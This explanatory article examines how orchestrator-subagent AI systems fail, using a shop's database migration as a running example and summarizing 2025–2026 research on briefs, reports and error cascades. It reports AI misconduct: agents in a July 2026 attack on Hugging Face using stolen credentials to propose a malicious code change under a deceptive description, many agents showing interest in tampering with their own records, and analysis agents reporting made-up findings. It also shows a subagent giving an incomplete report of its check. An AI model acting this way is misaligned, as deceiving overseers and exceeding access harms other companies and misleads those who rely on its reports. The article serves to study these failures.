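# How AI systems with an orchestrator and many subagents fail, and how the failures become catastrophic

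## Orchestrators, subagents and what changes while they run

AI systems that carry out long jobs often consist of several agents, one of which directs the others. An agent here is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a file editor or a database connection, reads the result and chooses again. The directing agent, called the orchestrator, splits the job into parts, starts other agents, called subagents, to do them, and acts on what they send back. AI companies and their customers use this arrangement for programming, web research and mathematics.

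Systems with an orchestrator and many subagents can fail in ways that a lone agent cannot. While they run, the number of agents changes, as do the information each agent has, the order in which they act, and the state of the databases, files and servers they share. A fault caused by these changes may only mean repeating an hour of work, or it may permanently destroy records.

### The agent loop and its context

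*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal agents that follows a design called ReAct. The model writes down a thought, takes an action and receives an observation, then repeats these steps until it judges the task complete or finds that it cannot continue. Each observation is added to the agent's context, which is the text the model uses to decide what to do: its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools.

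Context has a limited length, and a long job fills it. Zhu and colleagues explain that problems start before the context is full, because models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. Once it is full, crude software drops the oldest text, which may include an instruction that still applies. More careful software has a model summarize the history. If the summary leaves out a constraint, the agent keeps working without it, no error message appears, and the original text is gone.

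Ordinary software called the harness surrounds the model and runs the loop. According to *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), the harness executes the tools, assembles the context and ends the run, and with several agents it also controls when each one acts and what information each one receives. No agent sees another's context unless something passes the text on. An orchestrator may therefore direct ten subagents without having read anything they have read.

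### A shop moves its order records

In an invented example, a shop keeps 200,000 order records in an old database. Its website, warehouse program and accounting program all read from and write to that database. The owner tells an orchestrator to move the order records to a new database and then delete the old one. The shop stays open while the orchestrator works, and takes about 60 orders an hour.

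The orchestrator begins with a plan to have the records copied, have the copy checked against the original, redirect the three programs to the new database, and delete the old one. Deletion has to come last, but only the plan enforces that order.

Next the orchestrator spawns a subagent, meaning it starts a new agent during the run, and writes it a brief, the instruction for its part of the work. In the web-research system in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a brief contains a bounded objective, the relevant evidence and the constraints still open, so the subagent doesn't need the orchestrator's full history. A brief for the copying subagent might include the names of both databases, a list of the tables to copy and a warning that new orders keep arriving. The subagent then works through its own loop, in its own context, and sends back a report.

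A report usually summarizes the work and leaves out most of the record behind it. In the web-research system, reports contain findings, citations and remaining uncertainties. A checking step examines each report before the orchestrator receives it, and a report that fails goes back for more research or revision.

The orchestrator then combines the reports with what it already has and either starts another round or stops. The research system checks its final answer once more before releasing it. The shop has no equivalent check, because its last step is a deletion and checking afterward could only show what the shop had lost.

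An orchestrator, its subagents and any subagents they start form an agent tree. The tree's depth is its number of levels, and its fan-out is the number of subagents that one agent starts. The shop's tree has one subagent each for copying, checking, redirecting and deleting, so it has a depth of two, a fan-out of four and five agents. If the copying subagent starts five more to copy 40,000 records each, the tree has three levels and ten agents. Trees grow quickly when every agent delegates. With a fan-out of ten, a three-level tree has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents.

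### Pipelines, peers and single agents

People also use the word "multi-agent" for arrangements that have no orchestrator, and evidence about those may not carry over to agent trees.

| Arrangement | What decides the next step | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with tools | The agent | One context holds everything |
| Fixed pipeline | Program code, written in advance | Each stage sees what the code hands on |
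| Equal peers | Each agent, for itself | Agents read what the others post |
| Agent tree | The orchestrator, during the run | Subagents see briefs; the orchestrator sees reports |

A tool takes declared inputs and returns a structured value. An orchestrator can call a subagent in much the same way, sending text and getting text back. But between the call and the reply, the subagent chooses its own actions, and the orchestrator doesn't see them.

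The distinction between a pipeline and an agent tree is clearer in theory than in practice. *OpenCollab* (2026), a framework for coding agents, supports both. In its workflows, code issues every handoff from one agent to the next, so every agent is guaranteed to run. In its teams, handoffs depend on the agents, and an experiment showed that handoffs may not happen at all. The paper concludes that a difference in success rate between a team and a single agent can't be attributed to the team's organization. Zhu and colleagues report that developers described the same problem as "pseudo-orchestration", in which a nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and delegates little. Zhu's framework combines the two approaches by having a model draw up a graph of tasks and dependencies, which ordinary code then executes.

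Peers work without a director. In *s$^3$* (2026), each agent has its own history and copy of the tools, and the agents share only the messages they choose to send and read. Subagents may have even less contact with each other. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, built orchestrated teams in which the workers never hear from each other, so every finding has to go through the orchestrator.

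### The orchestrator's five decisions

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works up to May 2026 and divides the orchestrator's role in a run into five decisions.

The orchestrator decides when to spawn subagents. The shop's orchestrator could have one subagent copy all 200,000 records or divide them among five, and each new subagent adds to the cost. It is hard to establish whether spawning a given subagent was worth it, because the run doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Zhang points out that logs of actual runs can't provide this comparison unless some runs made the other choice from the same starting point.

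The orchestrator decides which subagent gets the work. The subagent that made the copy already has the details in its context, so it could check its own work. A new subagent would lack those details and the assumptions that came with them. Some systems list subagents and tools together, so the orchestrator can call a tool directly instead of delegating.

The orchestrator decides the content, length and format of every brief and message it sends. If the brief omits that the shop is still open, the subagent copying the old database may treat it as a finished archive.

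The orchestrator then decides whether to combine results by summary, by vote or by a structured merge. The two trained methods that Zhang found for this step both rely on a language model to summarize the reports, which loses detail and gives no calibrated measure of how certain each claim is. Suppose the copying subagent reports success and the checking subagent reports three mismatched records. "Copy complete, minor discrepancies" would be a reasonable summary of both reports, but it wouldn't give enough detail to justify a deletion.

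Last, the orchestrator decides when to stop. In principle, it should weigh the expected gain from one more step against the resources that step would use. Zhang found no published method that trains a model to do this. The surveyed systems stop when an outside check signals success or when they reach a fixed limit on steps. Training the other decisions can also go wrong; for example, an orchestrator can learn never to delegate.

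### What changes during a run

Older mathematical models of cooperating agents assume a fixed set of agents, $I = \{1, \dots, n\}$. Zhang replaces this with $I_t$, the set of agents that exist at time $t$, and gives the orchestrator two more actions: start an agent with a given role and context, and remove an agent. The number of agents becomes part of the system's state. The log of such a run is a graph. Its points are events (decisions, spawns, messages, tool calls, returned reports, merges), and its links show which event depended on which. A single agent's graph is a line, while an agent tree's graph branches where subagents start and joins where their reports come back. The same job run twice can produce two different graphs. The shop's orchestrator may choose a five-agent tree or a ten-agent one, so testing the first leaves the second untested.

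What each agent knows also changes, so the agents end up with different information. Suppose the copying subagent discovers at two o'clock that several thousand old orders lack a postcode and that the new database rejects them. The checking subagent, briefed at one o'clock, doesn't know this. It will count the missing orders as errors, or miss them entirely if it was briefed to compare only the records that arrived. The orchestrator learns of the problem if it is in the report.

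Nobody knows beforehand how long each subagent will take. If the orchestrator waits for all of them, the slowest one delays the run, but if it doesn't wait, it may act on incomplete information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) observed the second problem in teams whose lead agent consults specialists by message and then files a result. In some runs the lead filed before a specialist it had contacted had replied, and the share of such runs rose with team size. The paper calls the failure structural, because a larger team leaves more requests open when the lead files.

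The systems that agents share also change while the agents work. If copying the shop's database takes two hours, the copy misses up to 120 new orders unless somebody arranges to capture them. In coding work, subagents change the same program at the same time. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) counted periods in which five or more passing tests began to fail and most of them later passed again. It found more of these periods with parallel subagents than with a single agent. Agents also share hardware. *s$^3$* describes how agents on one model server compete for a fixed number of slots and for the memory that holds their histories, so adding agents can slow all of them down.

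### Why people build agent trees, and how large they get

The most obvious reason to use subagents is speed, since several can work at once. Each also starts with a fresh context, so the whole job can exceed what one context holds.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has the largest trained orchestrator on public record. Its Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and K2.6 raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Zhang treats these as the company's own figures, not reproduced results, and notes that most academic experiments run for 10 to 100 steps. At Anthropic, 16 copies of Claude working in parallel wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over about 2,000 sessions.

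OpenAI has used far more agents. In September 2026 it announced that 10,000 of them had worked together for a few days to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has since said that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents. He said 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run the comparison because it was too expensive. He attributed less than 10% of the result to the use of many agents, and most of it to the underlying model. The same article says that OpenAI's current agents form their own structures as the task requires, so the 10,000 may not have been arranged as a tree under one orchestrator.

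Returns diminish well before that size. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Understanding AI summarizes it, shows the largest gain between one agent and ten, and much smaller gains beyond. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, quantifies the effect with a parameter that economists call λ, or "stepping on toes". In their usual model, the rate of progress is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power λ, so λ = 1 means no loss from working in parallel. Ord estimates that λ is 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. At those values, ten agents progress 3.2 to 5 times as fast as one, and a hundred agents 10 to 25 times as fast.

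Several agents have also scored higher than one. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic reported 83.73% for a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent and 86.57% for several. A table in R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% and 93.3% for the later Mythos 5. But several agents generally use more computation than one, and a single agent might also have scored higher with the same computation. Zhang estimates the cost of a run by adding up the price of the text that each subagent processes and the tool calls it makes, then adding the cost of the orchestrator, which a single agent avoids.

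The case for teams is much weaker when comparisons hold cost equal. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) fixed the number of model calls on 134 simulated household tasks, and the team beat one agent by 1.5 percentage points, a difference well within chance. When the team could use two to three times as much computation, the two tied at 73.9%. Coding results are mixed. On one task in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding*, parallel subagents scored 85.4 points after four hours and a single agent scored 73.0, but at equal cost the single agent finished 6.7 points ahead. On another task the subagents won by 10.3 points at equal cost, although the researchers had picked that task partly because it had favoured subagents before. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams which spawned four or five workers outscored a solo agent but took longer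 and cost more, so teams do not always save time.

How well a team of agents performs depends heavily on how it is put together. *SoL-Pi* (2026) set coordinators over five groups of four workers and had them reduce the number of machine cycles a small program takes. One version got it down to 1,127 cycles for $60, clearly faster than the 1,333 cycles a single agent reached for $39. The same arrangement on different surrounding software reached only 1,366 cycles and cost $82. *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, in the magazine Science News, reports on a Google DeepMind preprint from late 2025 that found teams often did worse than one agent.

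The best evidence that a group of agents can do what its members cannot comes from a study of peer agents from Microsoft Research and Berkeley. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared folder and a common log, and had them play the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Newer models handle that benchmark easily, so the researchers chose an older one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fails most of the games and leaves room for improvement. Five communicating agents solved as many games as 33 independent ones. Teams of five solved one game 65% of the time that a single agent had failed in all 64 attempts. The advantage disappeared when five agents had to share one agent's budget of moves. On a set of terminal tasks, where feedback may not rank partial solutions reliably, two communicating agents did no better than two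 separate attempts.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an orchestrator would add to this, using tasks where a program can score every attempt. They replaced the shared forum of a ten-agent team with a manager that assigned work and collected reports. On all three tasks they report, the managed teams scored below both the peer teams that used the forum and unconnected agents. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average peer team scored 76.5. The researchers attribute the lower scores to a bottleneck, since workers wait for the manager and share findings only through it.

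They also explain why one enormous group is a poor bet. If a budget of $B$ agents pays for $B/k$ separate teams of size $k$, the expected score of the best team is roughly

$$V_k(B) \approx \mu_k + \sigma_k \sqrt{2 \ln (B/k)},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average score of such a team and $\sigma_k$ the spread of its scores. A single team of 100 has $B/k = 1$, the logarithm is zero, and only the average remains. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks that the researchers tried, by 8% to 30%, though they ran the largest teams only a few times each. For the shop the advice is of little use. It can keep the best of ten mathematical proofs and throw away the rest; it has only one old database to delete.

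### Dynamic failure and catastrophic failure

A dynamic failure arises from how the agents interact over time, and examining any single agent alone would not reveal it. The practical test is whether a careful reader would find the fault by reviewing the brief, context and actions of one agent at a time.

*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes agents that planned the movements of nine simulated robots. In ten runs without a step for correcting the combined plan, every robot reached its destination, but each run had between one and five collisions. These were all between robots that belonged to different agents, so checking one agent's robots alone would have found nothing wrong.

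Now suppose the shop's copying subagent drops the decimal point from every price. Other agents may rely on the wrong prices, but the original fault is not dynamic. It is in one agent's work, and anyone who compares a few records will find it.

A failure is catastrophic if its harm is large and cannot be undone, or if it spreads beyond the system before anyone can stop it. If the deleting subagent starts when half the records are still uncopied and the shop has no backup, the shop permanently loses the only record of 100,000 orders, which is catastrophic. The same mistake is not catastrophic if the shop made a complete backup just before the job began, because the owner can restore the records by evening. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents took part, also counts as catastrophic because it reached another company's systems.

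A failure can meet either definition without meeting the other. The robots' collisions are dynamic but harmless, since anyone can run the simulation again. One agent with a careless brief and permission to delete can cause a catastrophe without any interaction. "Large" has no fixed threshold. If the shop had lost only the 120 orders that arrived during the copying, the loss would still have been permanent, but whether it counted as large would depend on the shop.

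## What the orchestrator passes down, gets back and overlooks

The shop's orchestrator sends briefs to its subagents, reads their reports, and decides from those reports whether to delete the old database. It never opens the order records itself. Information can go missing in the briefs, in the reports, and in the orchestrator's own context once a long job has filled it.

### What a brief leaves out

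*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), an essay from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives a simple example. An orchestrator has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. Neither brief, as Yan words it, mentions Flappy Bird. The first subagent misreads its brief and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird.

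Yan argues that sending the user's original request along with each brief isn't enough to fix this. In a real product, the request has usually developed over several exchanges with the user, and the orchestrator may have looked things up before deciding how to split the job. Any detail from those exchanges or lookups can change how a subagent should read its brief. He therefore recommends passing on full traces, the complete records of what earlier agents wrote and did.

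Two subagents that start at the same time with the same full trace still can't see each other's work. If nobody has specified a visual style, one may draw a bird that clashes with the other's background. Yan concluded that developers should by default use one agent with one continuous context.

Yan's Flappy Bird example is an illustration, and he gives no counts, but he describes a similar failure in real products. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions and made the wrong edit. By the time of the essay, a single model more often chose and made the edit.

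Yan also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used subagents cautiously in June 2025. It usually gave them questions to answer rather than code to write, and it never worked in parallel with them. A year later, developers were using it differently. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which four subagents worked on the same program at once.

Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, discovered in a later session that his subagents were missing some of his instructions. He had loaded "skills", files of guidance on topics such as coding or design, into the main session and assumed that the subagents would follow them, but subagents receive these files only if the orchestrator passes them on. Garg considered making the orchestrator ask for his approval before starting each subagent, but expected that he would soon approve the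 requests without thinking. Instead, he told it to name the relevant skill files in each brief.

The shop's orchestrator makes a less visible omission. It treats the check as the last safeguard before the deletion, but its brief to the checking subagent reads only "Verify that the new order database matches the old one." The brief doesn't mention the deletion or require a comparison of every record, so the subagent compares only a sample, which would be sensible for a routine check.

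### What a report claims

The checking subagent picks 500 of the 200,000 records at random, compares them field by field, and finds no differences. It reports "All records verified, no mismatches," which is true of the 500 it compared. The orchestrator sees only the report, so it assumes all 200,000 were checked and orders the deletion.

If a fraction $p$ of the records is damaged, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no damaged record is about

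$$(1 - p)^n.$$

With 200 damaged orders, $p$ is 0.001, and a random sample of 500 contains no damaged orders about 61% of the time. A clean sample of 500 shows only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.6% of the records, or 1,200 orders, are damaged. If the subagent had compared the first 500 rows instead of a random selection, even that limit wouldn't hold, because the damage might all be in recent orders.

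The comparison contained no mistake and nobody lied, but the subagent's report left out that only 500 of 200,000 records had been compared. The subagent had this number in its context, and reporting it would have given the orchestrator a reason to wait.

The harness can also remove evidence. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial harness that limits a subagent's report to 8 KB, roughly 1,300 words. It stores the citations separately, where the orchestrator's model doesn't read them. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the orchestrator receives claims without their sources.

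When a command prints more than 20,000 characters, the same harness shows the agent only the beginning and the end and saves the rest in a file. It adds a notice that the agent must not infer success from the preview. Without that notice, an agent might see no errors in the preview and report that the command worked, missing errors in the middle of the output.

Asking a subagent how sure it is may not help the orchestrator judge its answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that debated questions over several rounds. The agents became more confident even when their answers were wrong, and the paper advises against using stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust.

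### When the orchestrator's context fills

Subagents are useful partly because they keep what they read out of the orchestrator's context. In Garg's session, the orchestrator suggested checking on the four subagents while they were running, and Garg agreed. He expected a short summary, but the tool returned one subagent's entire raw transcript into the orchestrator's context. The transcript contained tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) of reasoning and tool output. A second status check had the same result.

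Garg then asked the orchestrator to criticize how it had handled the job. It rated the status checks as more wasteful than all the work the four subagents had duplicated. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, so he treats this ranking as the orchestrator's opinion. He is sure only that the transcripts entered the context and that this used many tokens unnecessarily.

The transcripts stayed there. A model has no memory between calls, so the harness normally sends it the whole history again at every turn. Ali and colleagues give the arithmetic: if each turn adds $\bar{m}$ tokens on average, then over $k$ turns the model processes about

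$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\bar{m}$$

tokens of history. A single 40,000-token transcript followed by 50 more turns adds two million tokens of reading. Providers charge about a tenth of the usual price for text that they have recently processed and stored, so the bill may be tolerable. The stored text still takes up just as much of the context.

Garg worries more about distraction than about running out of room, and he argues that a larger context only lets more irrelevant text build up. He noticed that the session had become harder to reason about than the code, but he doesn't report that the orchestrator forgot its plan, which would be stronger evidence.

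Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, tried to measure how context affects an orchestrator's choices. (They are a different team from the one behind SemaClaw.) At each step, their orchestrator chooses one of $n$ subagents, giving subagent $i$ the probability $p_i$. The researchers measure its uncertainty by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is zero when the orchestrator is certain. With seven subagents and no preference among them, it is about 2.8. They then describe how the average entropy changes over time $t$ as

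$$\bar{H}(t) = A e^{-\gamma t}\sin(\omega t + \phi) + \beta \ln(t+1) + H_0.$$

The first term represents the orchestrator's search for a suitable subagent, which oscillates and decays. The second term grows as context accumulates, and $\beta$ is meant to capture how much the added history increases the orchestrator's uncertainty. The constant $H_0$ is the uncertainty that remains regardless of task or history.

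The researchers fitted the formula to six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest $\beta$, at 0.87, and still got 40% to 55% of its third and fourth steps right. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 1.37, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 22% by the second step. These results agree with the theory, but the formula has six adjustable constants and was fitted over only six steps, so it would probably fit many patterns, whatever caused them.

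An intervention gives better evidence that reports matter. Replacing the subagents' outputs with clean, correct evidence lowered $A$ from 3.16 to 0.49 and $\beta$ from 0.47 to 0.16. Inserting misleading signals instead raised $A$ to 9.85, so bad reports clearly made the orchestrator's choices less settled. But the misleading signals also lowered $\beta$, to 0.32, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that $\beta$ measures the burden of a noisy history.

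Harness designers try to preserve the plan when the harness shortens the history. The harness that Ali and colleagues describe starts summarizing when the history fills 80% of the available space. It keeps the user's requirements and the latest 4 to 12 messages word for word, and has a cheaper model summarize the decisions, constraints and rejected approaches. If the summary is empty or degraded, the harness discards it and keeps the original history. In the shop, a condition the owner had written, such as "delete nothing until every record matches", would survive, but one the orchestrator had set for itself would survive only if the cheaper model included it in the summary.

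Garg's remedy was a few standing rules for his orchestrator. It should start two to four subagents at a time, avoid fetching a transcript to answer a simple question, and consider merging tasks that involve the same files. He wrote the last rule because two of his four subagents had each studied the same part of the program from scratch. He tuned the numbers to his own work with Claude Sonnet 5 and doesn't expect them to suit everyone.

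### How often these losses cause failure

MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, is an early taxonomy of multi-agent failures. As Pitre and colleagues summarize it, failures come from system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification, and they depend on the set-up. The clashing bird and background would count as misalignment, and the shop's 500-record check as weak verification.

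Zhu and colleagues attribute a substantial majority of the failures they analysed to the orchestrator, and 32.4% to subagents. The failures came from four kinds of system, which did in-depth research, wrote code, operated a web browser, or answered questions from retrieved documents. The split depends on how blame is assigned when two agents contribute to a failure. If the shop loses orders, one analyst might fault the subagent for its misleading report, and another might fault the orchestrator for giving a vague brief and believing the answer. The result is a reason to look closely at orchestrators, but I would not assume the percentage holds for agent trees in general.

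In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested 25 models, most of them from 2025, as orchestrator. Each directed seven subagents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 679 tasks, with at most 20 steps per task. The most successful orchestrator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 44.1% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the most individual steps right, 60.8%, but completed only 29.3% of the tasks. Because the subagents used much older models, these rates are a poor guide to what a current agent tree would achieve.

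Pitre and colleagues offer the largest count, although they studied a different kind of system, in which agents answered the same question, read one another's answers, and revised their own over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks in fields including medicine, finance, coding and ethics, using teams of downloadable models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round, and the researchers used language models to classify what went wrong in those. The automatic labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 200.

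Agents failed to correct a mistake in 94.9% of the 3,211 runs, and the group's decision process failed in 83.4%. The first figure is high partly because of how the runs were selected, since a debate that lasts several rounds and still ends wrong has almost by definition failed to correct itself. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

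Some of the teams had a moderator or supervisor over the debate. These teams swung between answers less often than the others, but they failed about as often overall. This is only indirect evidence about orchestrators, because a supervisor who hears several answers to one question can compare them, whereas the shop's orchestrator gets one report on the copying and one on the checking. The researchers also acknowledge that their data don't fully cover software agents, or long jobs in which agents interact mainly through tools and files.

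Letting agents retrieve documents reduced failures far more than changing how the agents were organized. On two sets of questions that each require several facts, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect.

### Investigators who relied on subagents

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two worked for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they had to read about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol,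 which often managed large nested trees of subagents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit.

The results contained errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless-looking description, but never made clear that this was deceptive. From another account, the investigators couldn't tell whether the analysis agent had confirmed that a risky experiment took place or had only found an agent planning it.

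The wording of instructions also affected the results. In one search, at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, but the investigators think the classifying model applied the criterion too narrowly. Earlier searches found a share of around 50%, using looser criteria that also covered some other kinds of tampering. An analysis agent set up another classification, and the investigators did not have time to check what surrounding text the classifying model received for it.

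The investigators tried to check the agents' work by hand, but excerpts made little sense without the long passages around them. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Checking a claim properly could mean doing much of the reading the investigators had delegated to save time, so they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

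Some results were easier to test. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so an analysis agent helped build a method for estimating them. To check the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions. The investigators had no such correct answers for questions like whether an agent had meant to deceive.

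Wijk and colleagues give no overall error rate. They found that better prompts helped somewhat, and they believe a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without the agents. They noticed no case of an analysis agent lying, but they aren't confident they would have detected one.

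### Would complete records or stronger models help?

If summaries lose information, the orchestrator could read the complete records instead, but it would process far more tokens. Suppose each of the shop's four subagents produces a record of 50,000 tokens. The four records add 200,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context, compared with 8,000 for four reports of 2,000 tokens each. Over 20 further turns, the orchestrator processes four million tokens of records or 160,000 tokens of reports. Agent teams use many tokens even without sharing complete records. According to Anthropic's figures, which Ali and colleagues cite, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many.

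Sharing complete records among subagents costs more still. If $n$ subagents work one after another, each produces $L$ tokens, and each receives all the earlier records, they receive

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,L$$

tokens in total. For ten subagents and 50,000-token records, that is 2.25 million tokens, and the last subagent starts with 450,000 tokens of other agents' work. They also have to take turns, because a subagent can't read a record that another hasn't yet produced. The shop would give up the speed that parallel work was supposed to provide.

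Yan acknowledges that even a single agent's history eventually outgrows its context window. For very long jobs, he suggests using a separate model to compress the history into key events and decisions, but warns that this is hard to get right. Like a subagent's report, the compressed history is a summary and can omit the same kind of detail.

A compromise is to store the complete records in files, which add little to the orchestrator's context until it opens them. But if a subagent reports only "All records verified" or otherwise gives no hint of trouble, the orchestrator has no reason to open the files.

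Ali and colleagues provide the best support for relying on stronger models. They scored six models on delegation, using tasks that required the model to start one or more subagents and merge their results. Their table also lists how much each model's average quality on other tasks changed when a new harness replaced an older one.

| Model | Maker | Delegation score | Change in quality on other tasks |
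|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | Writer | 0.86 | +0.079 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.85 | +0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Google DeepMind | 0.70 | +0.050 |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu AI | 0.58 | +0.028 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | Google DeepMind | 0.45 | +0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 | Alibaba | 0.42 | −0.031 |

All the authors work for Writer, which makes both the harness and the highest-scoring model. The evaluation had only 22 tasks across nine areas, so probably only a few tested delegation, and a panel of language models judged the results. The older harness couldn't delegate, so the scores don't show whether the models would have done better without subagents. Still, the gap between 0.42 and 0.86 is wide enough that the choice of model probably matters, though even at 0.86 about one delegated task in seven fails.

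Zhu and colleagues found that more reasoning can make an orchestrator worse. When they switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort, it used about 69% fewer tokens and its share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. They think the model's long reasoning crowds out the instructions and reports in its context. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the effort setting changes more than the length of the text.

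They also rated how accurately each orchestrator understood and used what its subagents sent back. All 25 models scored between 58 and 70 out of 100, and the more capable ones had no clear advantage. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model, scored 70.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 66.2 and GPT-5 at 62.5. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation show that the problem had not been solved by August 2026.

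The orchestrator can't tell from the sentence "All records verified" whether the checking subagent compared 500 records or all 200,000. A stronger subagent might mention its sample size without being asked, and a stronger orchestrator might ask for it. The shop could instead have an ordinary program compare all 200,000 records and count the differences, and block the deletion until the count is zero.

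## How one error spreads through the tree, and when the hierarchy stops it

A misleading report does no damage until another agent acts on it. The error can then cascade, spreading from the agent that made it to others that rely on its output. In an agent tree, errors spread down, up and sideways.

An error in the orchestrator's plan spreads down to its subagents. Suppose some old orders have the status code 9, which means the customer is waiting for a refund, but the shop's orchestrator takes them for test orders that nobody needs. It writes this assumption into the briefs, so the copying subagent skips these orders. The checking subagent also leaves them out of its comparison, so it finds no differences.

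An error in a subagent's report spreads up into the orchestrator's combined result. The copying subagent might report that the new database holds 200,000 orders, although 1,500 of those are duplicates and 1,500 real orders are missing. If the orchestrator then tells the owner that the copy is complete, the owner is misinformed too.

The same error spreads to another subagent if the orchestrator builds a later brief on it. The orchestrator might tell the checking subagent to "confirm that the new database contains 200,000 orders." That subagent counts 200,000 and reports success, confirming the first subagent's mistake even though the two never exchanged a message.

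### The arithmetic of dependent steps

If a job has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability $r$, the whole job succeeds with probability $r^n$. For 20 steps at 98%, that is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67,$$

so a third of the runs fail even though each step almost always works. For 99% of runs to succeed, each of the 20 steps would have to work 99.95% of the time.

Now suppose the orchestrator catches and repairs a fraction $d$ of the errors. The chance that the whole job succeeds rises to

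$$\bigl[1 - (1-r)(1-d)\bigr]^n,$$

which for $d = 0.8$ is $0.996^{20}$, or about 92%. With such an orchestrator, a job of 100 steps has the same 67% chance as a job of 20 steps without one.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a theorem on error amplification among $n$ agents working on separate subtasks. Error amplification is the chance that the combined result is wrong, divided by the chance that one agent is wrong. Without checks, this ratio can't exceed $n$. Ten agents that each fail 2% of the time produce a faulty result 18% of the time, an amplification of about nine. If a central agent catches 80% of the errors, the amplification falls to about two.

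These calculations assume that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely and that the orchestrator is equally likely to catch each error, but a single faulty brief makes both assumptions false.

Suppose the orchestrator splits the copying among ten subagents and sends them all the same brief. If each subagent had its own independent 2% chance of error, all ten would almost never be wrong together. If the 2% chance lies in the brief instead, all ten are right in 98% of runs and all ten are wrong in the other 2%. Failures become rarer, but each one is total, and no correct report remains to compare with the others. (Subagents built on the same model can also be wrong together when the brief is fine.)

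The orchestrator's checking fails in the same way. When it reads the ten reports, it still thinks that code 9 means a test order, and all ten reports are consistent with that mistake. If each report gave it an independent 80% chance of noticing the problem, it would miss the problem in all ten only about once in ten million runs, but the same mistake affects how it reads every report.

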